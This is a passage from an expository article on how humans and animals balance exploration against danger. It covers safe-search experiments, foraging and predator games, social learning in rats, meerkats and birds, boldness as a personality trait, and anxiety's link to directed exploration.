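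The researchers compared people's choices with an algorithm designed for safe search. It estimates each position's reward and the standard deviation of that estimate, then sets a lower and an upper bound three standard deviations either side. The safe set contains every position whose lower bound is above the red line. The algorithm then looks for two kinds of position within this set:

- Maximizers might be the best option available. Their upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound of any position.
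- Expanders might make the safe set larger. A good result there would raise the lower bound of some other position above the line.

Suppose the line is at 50 and the player is considering four positions.

| Position | Estimate | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Upper bound | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 2 | 64 | 76 | Safe, maximizer |
| B | 68 | 5 | 53 | 83 | Safe, maximizer |
| C | 57 | 2 | 51 | 63 | Safe, possible expander |
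| D | 65 | 8 | 41 | 89 | Not in the safe set |

If C is next to D and their rewards have a correlation of 0.5, a result of 63 at C would raise D's lower bound to about 56 (ignoring noise in the result), so C is an expander. An optimist with an uncertainty bonus of b = 2 would go straight to D, which scores 81.

In a second experiment, 62 people searched a grid of 121 tiles. In five rounds, which the researchers called risky, a result below 50 ended the round. The other five rounds had no such rule. The table shows how strongly people's choices were related to membership of each set.

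| Set | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Safe set | 0.85 | 1.85 |
| Maximizers | 0.82 | 1.16 |
| Expanders | −0.44 | 0.13 |

A coefficient of 0.85 means the odds of choosing a position were 2.3 times as high if it was in the safe set. People favoured safe positions and maximizers, but avoided expanders in the first experiment and barely sought them in the second. The preference for safe positions was weaker in the unconstrained rounds.

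Schulz and colleagues also compared rules that might predict individual choices. These included an uncertainty bonus, an uncertainty penalty and the chance of beating the best result so far. In the first experiment and the risky rounds of the second, the best predictor was the chance of staying above the line:

Φ((estimate − line) / standard deviation)

This is the energy-budget formula with the red line replacing the food a bird needs, so it penalises uncertainty only when the estimate is above the line. In the unconstrained rounds, no rule clearly predicted better than the others.

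*Better safe than sorry* (Schulz, Huys and colleagues, 2016), an earlier analysis of the experiments, suggests a two-step process. On the line, people seemed to reject any position with less than a 99% chance of being safe, then choose from the rest one with some prospect of improvement. On the grid, they seemed to consider only safety.

People scored higher in risky rounds than in unconstrained ones, partly because they explored more widely when no result could end the round. Their first choice in those rounds was often much worse than the tile they had been shown. The comparison is also biased toward the risky rounds, because each of them stopped at the first result below 50, while an unconstrained round could include many such results.

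People moved about as far between choices in both kinds of round, so caution did not simply mean staying close to known tiles. In the first experiment, the researchers varied the share of positions below the line from 55% to 80%, but this had no clear effect on how locally people searched.

Ignoring expanders may have been sensible in such short rounds. Suppose a player has ten choices and treats A as certain to give 70 points. In an unconstrained round, trying D once would gain her about 7 points in total, because she could return to D if it turned out to be better. In a risky round, D has a 3% chance of ending the game, and she would then lose nine later choices worth 70 points each. She therefore loses about 19 points on average by trying D, so it is worth trying only when it can't end the round.

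Choosing C first would be a safer way to learn about D, but it would earn 13 fewer points than A. Even perfect knowledge of D would be worth only about 12 points over the nine later choices. With 99 later choices it would be worth about 128, so expanding the safe set could easily be worthwhile. The experiments do not show whether people would do so in longer games.

### Avoiding simulated starvation

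In other games, players lose by starving. In *Maintaining Homeostasis by Decision-Making* (Korn and Bach, 2015), 22 people chose between pairs of imaginary foraging places. They began with one or two energy points, lost one each day and might gain some by foraging. Anyone who reached zero starved and won nothing, while survivors could win money for their remaining points.

For example, a player might start with two points and forage for three days, with a 40% chance each day of finding three points. She starves if she fails on both of the first two days, which happens 36% of the time. Her average final total is 2.5 points.

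This average already counts starvation as zero, so someone who only wanted to maximize winnings would give starvation no further weight. Yet the model that best explained people's choices overall combined the average with a separate aversion to starvation. The same model also fitted best when the researchers presented equivalent gambles as casino wheels, although the aversion was weaker. The evidence is modest, because models that included the probability of starvation fitted best for only 11 of the 22 participants.

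In *Heuristic and optimal policy computations in the human brain during sequential decision-making* (Korn and Bach, 2018), players' only goal was to survive for five days. Each day they chose to forage or wait. They lost one energy point if they waited and two if they foraged and failed. They mostly followed a simple rule of foraging when that day's chance of success was high, but their choices also partly reflected the best possible plan.

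The simple rule can put a player at unnecessary risk. A player with three points and two days left can wait twice and be certain to survive. If she instead forages on the first day because the chance of success is 60% each day, her chance of survival falls to 84%, even if she plays perfectly afterwards. With only one point left, waiting means certain starvation, so she should forage however poor the odds.

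### Virtual predators

In *The diminishing returns of distance* (Howlett, Simmons and colleagues, 2026), 40 adults played a game in which they moved a farmer around a grid of 25 fields while a wolf moved too. Harvesting depleted a field, so players had a reason to keep moving. If the wolf caught the farmer, the game ended and the player lost all the points from that game. On average, the wolf caught players in about 4 of the 18 games.

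Players avoided the wolf much more strongly when it was near. According to the average fitted values, moving from one step away to two was worth about eight times as much as moving from seven steps to eight. Players who were caught less often scored higher, even after allowing for the richness of the fields they chose, so caution was more beneficial here than in the balloon game. But players could always see the wolf, and the game did not test whether they would avoid places they knew little about.

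In *Context-dependent feature modulation shapes human decision policies in approach–avoidance conflicts*, Golowin, Duncan and colleagues (2026) added predators to Korn and Bach's survival game. Weather that made food easier to find also increased the danger. The 29 players foraged less when a predator was more likely. The model that best predicted their choices combined the chances of food and of a predator with two simple checks: whether they would starve immediately if they waited, and whether they had enough energy to wait until the end.

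The most direct evidence about exploration comes from *Using computer games to explore foraging-predation trade-offs and spatial learning in humans* (Subach, Dorfman and colleagues, 2026). Thirty-three people collected fruit from two trees, once with predators present and once without. The first tree they found became harder to reach with each visit, which encouraged them to look for the other.

People hid more when there were predators, and those who had played the safe version first also made about five fewer visits to the trees. But predators did not clearly change how long people took to find the second tree, which is one measure of exploration. People who were caught lost only two seconds and a point on the scoreboard, which may be too little to discourage searching.

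People also stayed cautious after the danger had passed. Those who started with the predators made only about two more visits when they moved to the safe version, even though they knew the predators were gone. Subach and colleagues could not rule out fatigue as part of the explanation.

### What survives the objection that nobody dies

All these games use small stakes. In the first experiment by Schulz and colleagues, a participant could earn a bonus of at most $1 over nine rounds, so ruining one round cost about 11 cents, and the next round started afresh. Unlike someone who makes a fatal mistake, players in the balloon game could also use what they learned from a burst on the next balloon.

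The games are also poor at identifying who takes risks in general. Renato Frey and colleagues reported in 2017 that people's behaviour in one such task correlated only weakly with their behaviour in others and with what they said about their own risk taking. According to *The assessment of affective decision-making*, earlier research found that scores in the balloon and card games were unrelated to scores in another common gambling task, though the scoring method may affect such comparisons.

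However, Lejuez and colleagues found that people who pumped more also reported more addictive and unsafe behaviour, and Dijkstra and colleagues cite experiments in which smokers took more risks than non-smokers in both the balloon and card games. The correlations may be weak partly because the games require different skills. Pleskac concluded from a similar fishing game that having to learn hidden odds may obscure the link with risky behaviour outside the laboratory.

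Weak correlations are a serious problem for judging one person from a balloon score, but they matter less for comparing the same people under different rules. If a red line makes almost everyone more cautious by a similar amount, its average effect can be clear even when the game ranks individuals badly. Weak correlations therefore don't undermine the finding that people focus more on safe options when a bad result can end the round.

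The size of the effect in these games does not carry over to real danger. A player who stops pumping too early loses a little money, and no choice in the game puts her life at risk. Korn and Bach suggest that people bring expectations from outside the laboratory, where running out of something essential can be disastrous. If so, players' caution may be a general habit rather than a response to the game's stakes.

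A better test would give two groups the same balloons and the same average loss from a burst. A burst would end the whole session for one group, while for the other it would end only that balloon but carry a larger fine. If the first group explored less, the cause would have to be losing the chance to continue, since the average loss would be equal.

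## Learning from others instead of exploring alone

A player in the balloon game has to risk a burst to find out how far she can inflate the balloon. Many animals can instead learn about a danger by watching another animal face it. According to *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* (Morishita and Suzuki, 2026), Adélie penguins wait until one of them dives, then follow if no predator appears.

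Waiting helps a penguin only if another one dives, the result is visible, and the observer will face much the same danger. A penguin that dives an hour later learns little from the first dive, because a seal could have arrived since.

### Rats that copy sick companions

Norway rats find out what other rats have eaten by smelling their breath. If a rat smells a new food together with carbon disulphide, a chemical in rat breath, it comes to prefer that food. This preference may last for weeks, according to *Social learning in humans and other animals*.

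In *A failure to find socially mediated taste aversion learning in Norway rats*, Bennett Galef and colleagues tested whether a sick rat's breath puts other rats off a food. They let rats eat a new food, made them ill with an injection, and then put them with healthy observers. The observers did not learn to avoid the food and even came to prefer it, as Noble, Todd and Tuci (2001) recount in *Explaining Social Learning of Food Preferences without Aversions*.

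Later experiments made the failure more surprising. In *Further evidence that Norway rats do not socially transmit learned aversions*, Galef, McQuoid and Whiskin found that rats that had learned to avoid a food lost much of their aversion after meeting a poisoned rat that had eaten that food. In *Effect of demonstrator reliability and recency of last demonstration*, Agee and Monfils (2018) made rats ill after they ate a food that a companion had eaten, but the rats relied on that companion as much as before.

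Rats can tell when a companion is ill. In a 1980 experiment, they avoided a liquid they had drunk while caged with a poisoned rat. Red-winged blackbirds learn from seeing a single bad reaction to food. *Social transmission in the wild predator population reduces predation on novel aposematic prey* reports that great tits attack fewer brightly coloured, distasteful prey after watching another bird react with disgust.

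### The survivor problem

Noble and colleagues investigated whether the explanation lay in how often toxins kill. They simulated up to 500 rats with inherited tendencies to try new foods, smell other rats' breath and respond to signs of illness. One in ten types of food was toxic.

When toxins rarely killed, the simulated rats evolved to try new foods for themselves. When a toxin killed about 40% of the rats that ate it, they evolved to copy healthy rats and avoid what sick ones had eaten. When it killed more than about 55%, they still copied other rats but ignored signs of illness, as real rats do.

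The main reason was that fatally poisoned rats died before they could return to the nest. At 40% lethality, only 3.3 of every 1,000 returning rats were sick, and deadlier toxins made them even rarer. The simulated rats also misjudged a companion's health 5% of the time, so out of 1,000 companions they would correctly identify about three sick ones but mistake about 50 healthy ones for sick. They would therefore reject a lot of good food. When the researchers let dying rats return to the nest, attention to illness evolved even when toxins were very deadly.

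Missing victims can mislead any observer who sees only the living. Suppose 100 foragers try each of two new foods.

| | Food A | Food B |
|---|---|---|
| Die out of sight | 20 | 5 |
| Return visibly ill | 5 | 20 |
| Return healthy | 75 | 75 |
| Share actually harmed | 25% | 25% |
| Share of returning foragers who look ill | 6% | 21% |

Food A seems safer to an observer at the camp, although it kills four times as many people. She could correct this mistake by comparing the number of foragers who fail to return with the number who go missing on ordinary trips. A rat that smells one companion at a time cannot make this comparison.

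A rat's survival after eating a food is good evidence that the food is safe if toxic foods kill almost every rat that eats them. Suppose one food in ten is toxic and rats try all foods equally often. If a toxic food kills 90% of the rats that eat it, the chance that a food smelled on a living rat's breath is toxic falls from 10% to 1.1%. If it kills only 20%, the chance is still 8.2%.

Slow poisons remove even this protection, because a fatally poisoned eater can look healthy for hours. Noble and colleagues note that rat poison manufacturers rely on a slow death, which gives other rats time to acquire a preference for the bait. The Californian mushrooms are also slow to cause symptoms, so seeing that others at the meal seem well offers little protection.

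### Teaching pups and recognising enemies

An experienced animal can also reduce the danger before a learner meets it. Thornton and McAuliffe (2006), in *Teaching in Wild Meerkats*, studied how pups learn to handle prey such as scorpions. Older meerkats kill or disable prey for young pups, often removing a scorpion's sting, and gradually introduce live prey as the pups grow, according to the University of Cambridge's *Wild meerkats school their young*.

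Adult meerkats judge a pup's age by its begging calls. They killed more of the prey when researchers played recordings of young pups, and left more alive when the calls came from older pups. Science News Explores' *Feeding School for Meerkats* describes how the researchers also gave some pups live, stingless scorpions for three days and others hard-boiled eggs. The pups that had practised on scorpions were then better at handling them.

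Blackbirds can learn from one another which animals to treat as enemies. Like many birds, they mob predators, harassing them as a group. In *Cultural transmission of enemy recognition* (1978), captive blackbirds saw another blackbird mobbing while an unfamiliar, harmless bird was present. The observers began to mob the harmless bird and continued when they later saw it alone. They learned less readily to mob an artificial object, much as Cook and Mineka's monkeys learned to fear toy snakes but not flowers.

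The response could pass along a chain of at least six blackbirds, even though there was no danger. Observation therefore spreads false alarms as well as useful warnings. Wood warblers may limit such mistakes by responding more strongly to a new sound when their neighbours are more alarmed, according to the Forest Biology Center's *Wood Warblers and social learning of fear*.

### Why copying won a tournament

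To find out when copying pays, Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2010), in *Why Copy Others?*, offered €10,000 for the best strategy in a computer tournament. They received 104 entries. The simulated agents could use 100 behaviours, whose payoffs sometimes changed without warning. In each round, an agent chose one of three moves:

- Innovate, which revealed the payoff of a random new behaviour.
- Observe, which showed a behaviour that another agent was using, with some errors.
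- Exploit, which used a known behaviour and earned its payoff.

Agents that earned more had more offspring. The best strategies learned almost entirely by observing, which surprised the organisers. Observing took as long as innovating and was less accurate, and in the first stage 53% of observations added nothing new to an agent's repertoire.

Copying won because agents used the best behaviour they knew, so observers saw behaviours that others had already filtered. An agent that innovates finds a random behaviour. If that is worth 1 on average, then in the distribution the tournament used, the better of two random behaviours is worth 1.5 on average, and the best of five is worth 2.3. When the researchers removed this filter, copying performed poorly.

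The winning strategy, called discountmachine, also trusted old information less. Suppose it saw a behaviour pay 4 ten rounds ago, the average payoff is 1, and each payoff has a 5% chance of changing per round. It would then estimate the behaviour's value as

4 × 0.95¹⁰ + 1 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰) = 2.8

No behaviour in the tournament could kill an agent, so copying succeeded without offering any protection from danger. The filter might even hide a hazard, because if a behaviour brought large rewards but killed one user in a hundred, the survivors would keep repeating it and others would keep copying them.

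People also benefit from seeing what others choose. In *Insights about the common generative rule underlying an information foraging task*, Naito, Katahira and Kameda (2022) had 47 people search alone and 74 search in pairs. Each person made 25 choices among 165 squares, where neighbouring squares gave similar rewards. Members of a pair saw each other's last choice but not the reward it earned.

People in pairs averaged about 3.3 points more than people playing alone in a game where the best square was worth between 80 and 120. They stopped trying new squares sooner and settled on good ones, though they were not clearly more likely to find the best one. Their advantage grew over six sessions with different layouts, which suggests that they also learned more about how rewards were arranged.

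### Copiers need explorers

Someone has to discover what others copy. In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, Rogers (1988) used this fact to show that copying can spread without making a population better off.

Suppose an animal's fitness is 2 if its behaviour suits the environment and 0 if it does not. Explorers always find the right behaviour but lose 0.5 through effort and danger, so their fitness is 1.5. Copiers adopt the behaviour of a random member of the previous generation at no cost. In each generation, there is a 10% chance of a disturbance that makes old information worthless, so that a copied behaviour is as likely to be wrong as right. If p is the share of copiers and u is the chance of a disturbance, a copier's average fitness is

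1 + (1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u))

| Share of copiers | Copier's fitness | Explorer's fitness | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1.90 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 1.50 | 1.66 |
| 89% | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| All | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |

Natural selection favours copiers until they make up 89% of the population. At that point, average fitness is no higher than if every animal explored, because copying outdated behaviour harms the population as much as exploring less benefits it.

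One reply is that animals need not copy blindly. A critical social learner copies first and explores only if the copied behaviour fails. If everyone in the example did this, copying would fail in 5% of generations, because half of all disturbances leave the right behaviour unchanged. Average fitness would rise to 1.975. Another reply, from Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, is that copying can raise average fitness if learners improve on what they copy, because the improvements then accumulate.

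These replies do not always succeed. Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009), in *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, simulated animals that could copy only their neighbours and whose offspring settled nearby. In these simulations, pure copying could spread even when it reduced average fitness below that of explorers, and under some conditions it outcompeted critical learning. In the tournament, too, the most successful strategies tended to produce low average payoffs when everyone used them.

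Critical learners must also be able to recognise when copying has failed and survive the failure. An animal that copies an outdated way of finding food may miss a meal and try something else, but one that copies a diet that has become poisonous may die.

Evidence is mixed on whether people leave exploration to others. Morishita and Suzuki cite experiments in which people explored less in groups than alone, although the groups performed better. In another experiment, people explored more after seeing others do so. When people could choose whom to learn from, they preferred partners who did less random exploration, perhaps because such partners seemed more successful.

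### Does company reduce neophobia?

An animal's companions can affect its caution even before any of them has tested the danger. In *Neophobia across social contexts in juvenile herring gulls*, Allaert, Knoch and colleagues (2025) tested 54 hand-reared gulls alone and in groups of four or five. They placed a plate of fish in front of either a familiar object or a new one.

| | Familiar object | New object | Extra delay |
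|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 5.2 seconds | 9.8 seconds | 4.6 seconds |
| In a group | 3.0 seconds | 3.5 seconds | 0.6 seconds |

These are the model's estimates of how long the gulls took to eat. The gulls failed to eat beside the new object 24 times when alone but only twice in groups. Competition for the fish may have made them eat faster in groups, but it would have done so beside the familiar object too, so it does not easily explain why the extra delay beside the new object shrank.

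Allaert and colleagues think the gulls felt safer because a group shares the risk. This explanation applies better to some dangers than others. If there is a 10% chance that a predator is hiding near the object and will catch one bird, each bird's risk falls from 10% alone to 2% in a group of five. But if there is a 10% chance that the fish is poisonous, each bird that eats it still faces a 10% risk.

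Company does not always have this effect. Ravens and crows have approached new objects more slowly with a companion than alone, possibly because each waits for the other to go first. Zebra finches were faster in company in one experiment and slower in others. The gulls were all about a month old and had grown up in similar conditions, so wild groups with older, more experienced birds might behave differently.

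### When the total danger falls

Waiting for someone else to go first can save many lives, but only if the first trial reveals what will happen to the rest. Suppose 20 foragers find a new food, and each would have a 10% chance of dying if they all ate it now. This could be because there is a 10% chance that the food kills everyone who eats it, or because it kills one eater in ten at random. If one forager tries it first, the others eat it only if she survives.

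| | Expected deaths if all eat at once | Expected deaths if one eats first |
|---|---|---|
| The food kills everyone or no one | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| The food kills one eater in ten at random | 2.0 | 1.8 |

In the first case, one exposure replaces 20. In the second, the first eater's survival is little evidence of the others' chances. Even in the first case, the others benefit only if they wait long enough and see the result. If the first eater dies unseen and the others assume she is well, they will eat the food and expected deaths will return to 2.

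Copying can also increase the total danger if it leads animals to try something they would otherwise have avoided. For example, rats lost their aversion to a food after meeting a poisoned companion.

If only one forager would have tested the food anyway, persuading another to do it transfers the risk, and reduces it only if the new tester can handle the danger better. An adult meerkat that removes a scorpion's sting probably runs less risk than a pup would, and artificial agents that consult a mentor rely on a similar difference in skill. If the group leaves the test to its weakest member, the others are safer but the total risk may be higher.

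## Boldness, shyness and anxiety as individual differences

When a group meets a new food or a possible predator, some animals regularly go first and others hang back. In 2007, Denis Réale and colleagues proposed separate names for two traits behind such differences. They defined boldness as how readily an animal takes risks in a familiar situation, such as the approach of a known predator. They defined exploration as how it responds to a new situation, such as a strange place or object, so a highly neophobic animal scores low on exploration. Many researchers use the words more loosely and call an animal bold if it quickly approaches something new.

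### How stable the differences are

A behaviour counts as a trait only if individuals differ in it consistently. Researchers measure this with repeatability, the share of variation that lies between individuals:

variance between individuals / (variance between individuals + variance within individuals)

Suppose different birds' average scores in an exploration test have a variance of 4, while each bird's own scores vary around its average with a variance of 6. Repeatability is then 4/(4 + 6), or 0.4. A bird that scores 5 points above the average for all birds in one test should score about 2 points above it in the next.

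The table's values for great tits come from *Natural selection and avian personality in a fluctuating environment* (Dingemanse, 2003), those for geese from *Personality predicts collective behavior in greylag geese* (Kleindorfer, Katsis and colleagues, 2025), and those for snails from *Personality variation in a marine snail and heterogeneous selection in natural populations*.

| Behaviour | Repeatability |
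|---|---|
| Great tits: movement in an unfamiliar room | 0.27 to 0.48 |
| Greylag geese: distance at which they flee from a person | 0.12 |
| Greylag geese: delay in approaching a new object | 0.48 |
| Marine snails: exploration | 0.32 |
| Marine snails: risk-taking | 0.30 |

Kleindorfer and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which behavioural traits had a mean repeatability of 0.37. At that level, we learn fairly little about an animal from a single test, but the average of three tests would have a repeatability of 0.64.

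Even a repeatable difference may come from an animal's circumstances. *Recent models for adaptive personality differences* describes a model in which two foragers choose between staying in a safe refuge and feeding where predators hunt. The one with lower energy reserves should leave the refuge first and return last. Feedback between feeding and reserves can preserve this difference for a while, so a hungry animal could look bold by nature in tests a few days apart. Past danger can also produce such differences, since fish that have detected chemical signs of predators become more neophobic.

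Dingemanse found that great tits' exploration scores were unrelated to their age or body condition. Relatives had similar scores, and inherited differences accounted for an estimated 22% to 41% of the variation. But individuals' ranks can change with age even when the average score does not. *Exploratory behavior undergoes genotype–age interactions in a wild bird* reports that, across many species, the correlation between animals' ranks at different stages of life is only about 0.3. According to *The Female Perspective of Personality in a Wild Songbird*, great tits also explore faster in later tests, probably because the room is no longer new. Comparing one bird's first test with another's third would therefore mix the effects of familiarity with differences in temperament.

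### Does boldness shorten an animal's life?

One popular theory holds that bold animals get more food and breed faster but die younger. Dingemanse and his colleagues tested whether boldness was linked to survival in a Dutch population of great tits. They caught the birds outside the breeding season, kept them overnight, and let each one into a room with five artificial trees. They counted each bird's flights and hops in the first two minutes, then released it near where they had caught it.

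The table shows which adults tended to survive better from one breeding season to the next.

| Winter | Beech nuts | Males | Females |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2000 | Few | Slow explorers | Fast explorers |
| 2000–01 | Many | Fast explorers | Slow explorers |
| 2001–02 | Few | Slow explorers | Fast explorers |

Fast explorers are also more aggressive, which may explain the pattern. Males dominate females, so females suffer most from competition for food when nuts are scarce, and aggression may help them. When nuts are plentiful, more birds survive the winter, and males face more rivals for territories in spring, when aggression may help them. But the study included only one winter with many nuts, so something else about that winter could have caused the reversal.

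In *Heterogeneous selection on exploration behavior within and among West European populations*, Mouchet, Cole and colleagues (2021) analysed data on more than 3,500 great tits from five populations followed for 4 to 18 years. On average, exploration had no clear effect on a combined measure of survival and breeding, but the effect varied between places and years. Differences between populations accounted for 47% of this variation and differences between plots within a population for 13%. Changes between years, some of them local, accounted for most of the rest. The favoured level of exploration changes over time, but it depends more on where a bird lives.

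Reviews of many species reach different conclusions about how boldness and exploration relate to survival. Smith and Blumstein (2008) found that bolder animals survived less well and more exploratory ones survived better. Moiron, Laskowski and Niemelä (2020), in *Individual differences in behaviour explain variation in survival*, analysed 125 estimates from 24 species and found no general link between risky behaviour and lower survival.

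| Setting | Average correlation between risky behaviour and survival | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.07 | −0.11 to 0.20 |
| Wild | 0.16 | 0.02 to 0.31 |
| Laboratory | −0.04 | −0.28 to 0.26 |

Risk-takers lived slightly longer in the wild, perhaps because they got more food or were already in better condition. The laboratory estimate has a wide interval that includes the wild estimate, so the link between risk-taking and survival may not differ between the two settings. The animals also differed, with mostly birds and small mammals in the wild and invertebrates in the laboratory.

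Moiron and colleagues consider the two reviews incomparable, because the earlier one did not separate lasting differences between animals from changes within each animal. This may not fully explain the conflict. An animal dies only once, so under their assumptions a single test of its behaviour should give

observed correlation = true correlation × √repeatability

With a repeatability of 0.36, a true correlation of −0.20 would appear as −0.12, weaker but still negative. Another possible reason is that Moiron and colleagues combined boldness, exploration, activity and aggressiveness into one measure of riskiness. If boldness shortens life and exploration lengthens it, as Smith and Blumstein found, the two effects would partly cancel out.

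Results also differ between individual studies. In *Harvest and natural predation shape selection for behavioural predictability*, hunted turkeys that stayed closer to dangerous places survived less well. Mathot, Arteaga-Torres and Wijmenga (2022), in *Individual risk-taking behaviour in black-capped chickadees*, found no link between risk-taking and annual survival. Dingemanse cites research on bighorn sheep in which bold ewes survived better than shy ones, but only in years when predators killed many sheep.

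### Bold leaders and exploratory followers

Bold and exploratory animals may also play different parts in a group. Kleindorfer and colleagues watched 117 greylag geese over four years. When a goose called to signal that it was about to leave, they counted how many geese flew off together within two minutes and noted which one followed first.

Bolder geese, which let a person come closer before fleeing, left in larger groups (estimated correlation 0.79). Geese that approached a new object sooner were more often the first to follow a goose other than their partner, but this correlation was only 0.20.

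The correlation of 0.79 describes lasting differences between geese, so it does not mean that boldness predicts group size on a particular day. Repeatability was 0.09 for group size and 0.12 for boldness. If nothing else linked the two, the correlation between a goose's score on one boldness test and its group size at one departure would be about 0.79 × √(0.09 × 0.12), or 0.08.

Kleindorfer and colleagues suggest that a bold leader may protect its followers from predators, and that exploratory followers may help the group find new feeding places. Neither benefit has been tested in the geese they studied.

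### Anxiety and directed exploration

Anxiety may make people reluctant to explore. Fan, Gershman and Phelps (2023) studied this possibility in two online experiments with 501 and 484 participants, reported in *Trait somatic anxiety is associated with reduced directed exploration*. Participants chose repeatedly between two slot machines. Each machine was labelled as stable, with a fixed average payout, or fluctuating, with an average that drifted. Payouts varied around the current average by the same amount on both kinds of machine, but a fluctuating machine's average was harder to estimate.

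The researchers used questionnaires to separate somatic anxiety (bodily symptoms such as sweating and trembling) from worry, low mood and low self-esteem. They then estimated how strongly relative uncertainty attracted people to a machine.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Average weight on relative uncertainty | 0.137 | 0.209 |
| Change for each standard deviation of somatic anxiety | −0.070 | −0.050 |
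| p-value of the change | 0.034 | 0.032 |

A person whose somatic anxiety was one standard deviation above average therefore had an uncertainty bonus about half the usual size in the first experiment and three-quarters in the second. Worry had no clear effect in either.

Both p-values are close to the usual threshold of 0.05, and the researchers tested four aspects of anxiety against three kinds of exploration without correcting for the number of tests. If no real effects existed, 12 independent tests would have a 46% chance of producing at least one false positive. The second experiment makes it less likely that the somatic result was due to chance. Low mood had a stronger statistical link with directed exploration in the first experiment (p = 0.003), but that link disappeared in the second.

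People with more somatic anxiety may explore less because they notice less uncertainty. In the second experiment, participants also rated their confidence in predicting each machine's payout. The more somatic anxiety they had, the less their confidence reflected real differences in uncertainty. But they gave these ratings only at the end of each block, so Fan and colleagues could not test whether the ratings explained earlier choices.

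Other studies of anxiety and exploration have conflicting results. *Reviewing explore/exploit decision-making as a transdiagnostic target for psychosis, depression, and anxiety* found six studies of anxiety, three linking it to more exploration and three to less. Anxiety went with more exploration in ordinary bandit games, and with less in foraging games, the Horizon Task and changing bandits. In *Lower levels of directed exploration and reflective thinking*, a study of 416 people, those with more symptoms of anxiety and depression did less directed exploration.

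Li, Lavalley and colleagues (2024), in *Directed exploration is elevated in affective disorders*, changed people's anxiety while they played the Horizon Task. Sixty-one people with anxiety or depression and 58 healthy people played it wearing a breathing mask, once normally and once with resistance that made breathing harder. With the resistance, the patients' directed exploration fell from 5.7 to 4.9 on the model's scale (p = 0.039). Directed exploration did not clearly change in the healthy people.

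Li and colleagues also report that patients explored more than healthy people when breathing normally, with an effect size of 0.39. This claim is weaker than it looks, because their detailed results give its p-value for a different finding, the patients' fall in exploration. They found no clear difference between the groups across both conditions.

Bari and Gershman found that people with more somatic anxiety were more willing to pay for information, but wanted it less when it was free. The first finding seems to contradict Fan and colleagues, but the second fits their results, because information was free in the slot machine game. Bari and Gershman also suggest that anxious people may avoid variable outcomes. This fits Fan and colleagues' results less well, because the stable and fluctuating machines were equally variable from moment to moment.

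### What small correlations can show

Most of these studies measured exploration in one game on one day, and a person's score in such a game is often unreliable. This weakens any correlation with anxiety:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the game × reliability of the questionnaire)

Suppose the true correlation is −0.30 and the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.90. If the game's reliability is 0.30, the value Witte and colleagues found for the Horizon Task, the expected correlation is only −0.16. A study of 120 people would have about a 40% chance of detecting it. With that many people, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.18 to be statistically significant, so any significant negative correlation would overstate the expected one.

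Dubois and Hauser (2022) calculated in *Value-free random exploration is linked to impulsivity* that they needed 190 people for a 95% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.26, and they tested 580. They would need about 1,300 people for the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10.

In *Emotions and individual differences shape human foraging under threat*, people who found uncertainty hard to tolerate seemed to forage differently in one sample, but this strong initial result did not replicate in a second. A link between somatic anxiety and worry did replicate. More anxious people were more likely to say they had avoided checking for a predator because they did not want to decide when to hide.

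The most credible finding is that somatic anxiety reduces directed exploration, at least in some people. Fan and colleagues found this link in both of their samples, and the breathing experiment supports it by changing anxiety directly, although only the patients responded. The evidence does not support a general rule that anxious people explore less, or that worry makes people explore more.

### Patients who almost never chose the less known option

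A group average can also hide people who behave very differently from the rest. Waltz, Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Differential Effects of Psychotic Illness on Directed and Random Exploration*, gave the Horizon Task to 108 patients with schizophrenia or a related disorder and 33 healthy people. About 21% of the patients almost never chose the more informative machine, even when it was clearly better. The other patients showed only slightly less directed exploration than the healthy group.

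Waltz and colleagues call the first pattern "extreme ambiguity aversion". Comparing long games with short ones would not identify it, because people who avoid the less known machine in both kinds of game score about zero on this comparison, the same as people who have no preference in either.

The pattern may come from misunderstanding the task rather than from disliking unknown odds. For example, if one machine has given 30 points three times and the other has given 60 once, a player who compares totals instead of averages will choose the first. Patients with lower scores on intellectual tests also did less directed exploration, which would fit this explanation but does not establish it. Nearly all the patients were taking antipsychotic drugs, which may also have affected their choices.

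### How avoidance sustains itself

A person or animal that never approaches a harmless thing doesn't learn that it is safe. Fan and colleagues point out that avoidance can grow stronger in a changing environment, because old information becomes less reliable.

Suppose a familiar machine always pays 5.5 points. After a bad result, a player estimates that a fluctuating machine pays 4, with a standard deviation of 1. The variance of her belief rises by 1 each round she does not play it. With an uncertainty bonus of b = 1, the fluctuating machine's score rises from 5 to 6 in three rounds, so she tries it again. With b = −1, its score falls from 3 to 2 in three rounds and to 1 in eight, so she keeps avoiding it, and her estimate stays at 4 even if it has become the better machine.

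An uncertainty bonus does not encourage people to explore when they feel no uncertainty. Li and colleagues note that a person may be confident that a situation is dangerous when exploring it would show otherwise. That person may then need another reason to approach, such as encouragement from a therapist. If the situation really is dangerous, however, staying away is protective.

Avoidance can also create lasting differences between individuals that started out alike. Suppose 100 identical birds visit a new feeder, and a passing hawk happens to frighten half of them. If the frightened birds never return, later tests at that feeder will show two consistent types of bird. Like the mice that kept avoiding a harmless object, the frightened birds would have no chance to learn that the feeder is safe. Testing them with something quite different could show whether they are generally shy or only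 afraid of that feeder.

### Why a mixture of types need not be adaptive

Bold and shy animals may coexist because each type is well suited to its own way of life, but a mixture can also persist if the differences have little effect on survival and breeding, as exploration did on average in the great tits. Movement between places can maintain the mixture too. The favoured type of great tit varied between places, but population, plot and year together explained only 4% of the variation in exploration among first-year birds, so many birds probably live where another type would do better.

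Comparing how long bold and shy animals live cannot show whether each type is well adapted, because they may differ in other ways. If well-fed animals are bolder and live longer, their good condition may explain both their boldness and their survival. Researchers would have to show that animals do worse when they behave like another type in the same condition and surroundings. Even then, a badly suited individual could belong to a successful family, because parents with varied offspring are less likely to lose them all in one bad year.

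## Bet-hedging and the evolution of caution

Producing varied offspring can be a form of bet-hedging, in which a lineage has fewer offspring on average in return for fewer disastrous generations. A cautious lineage can therefore outlast a bolder one even if its members usually have fewer offspring.

### Why one bad generation matters so much

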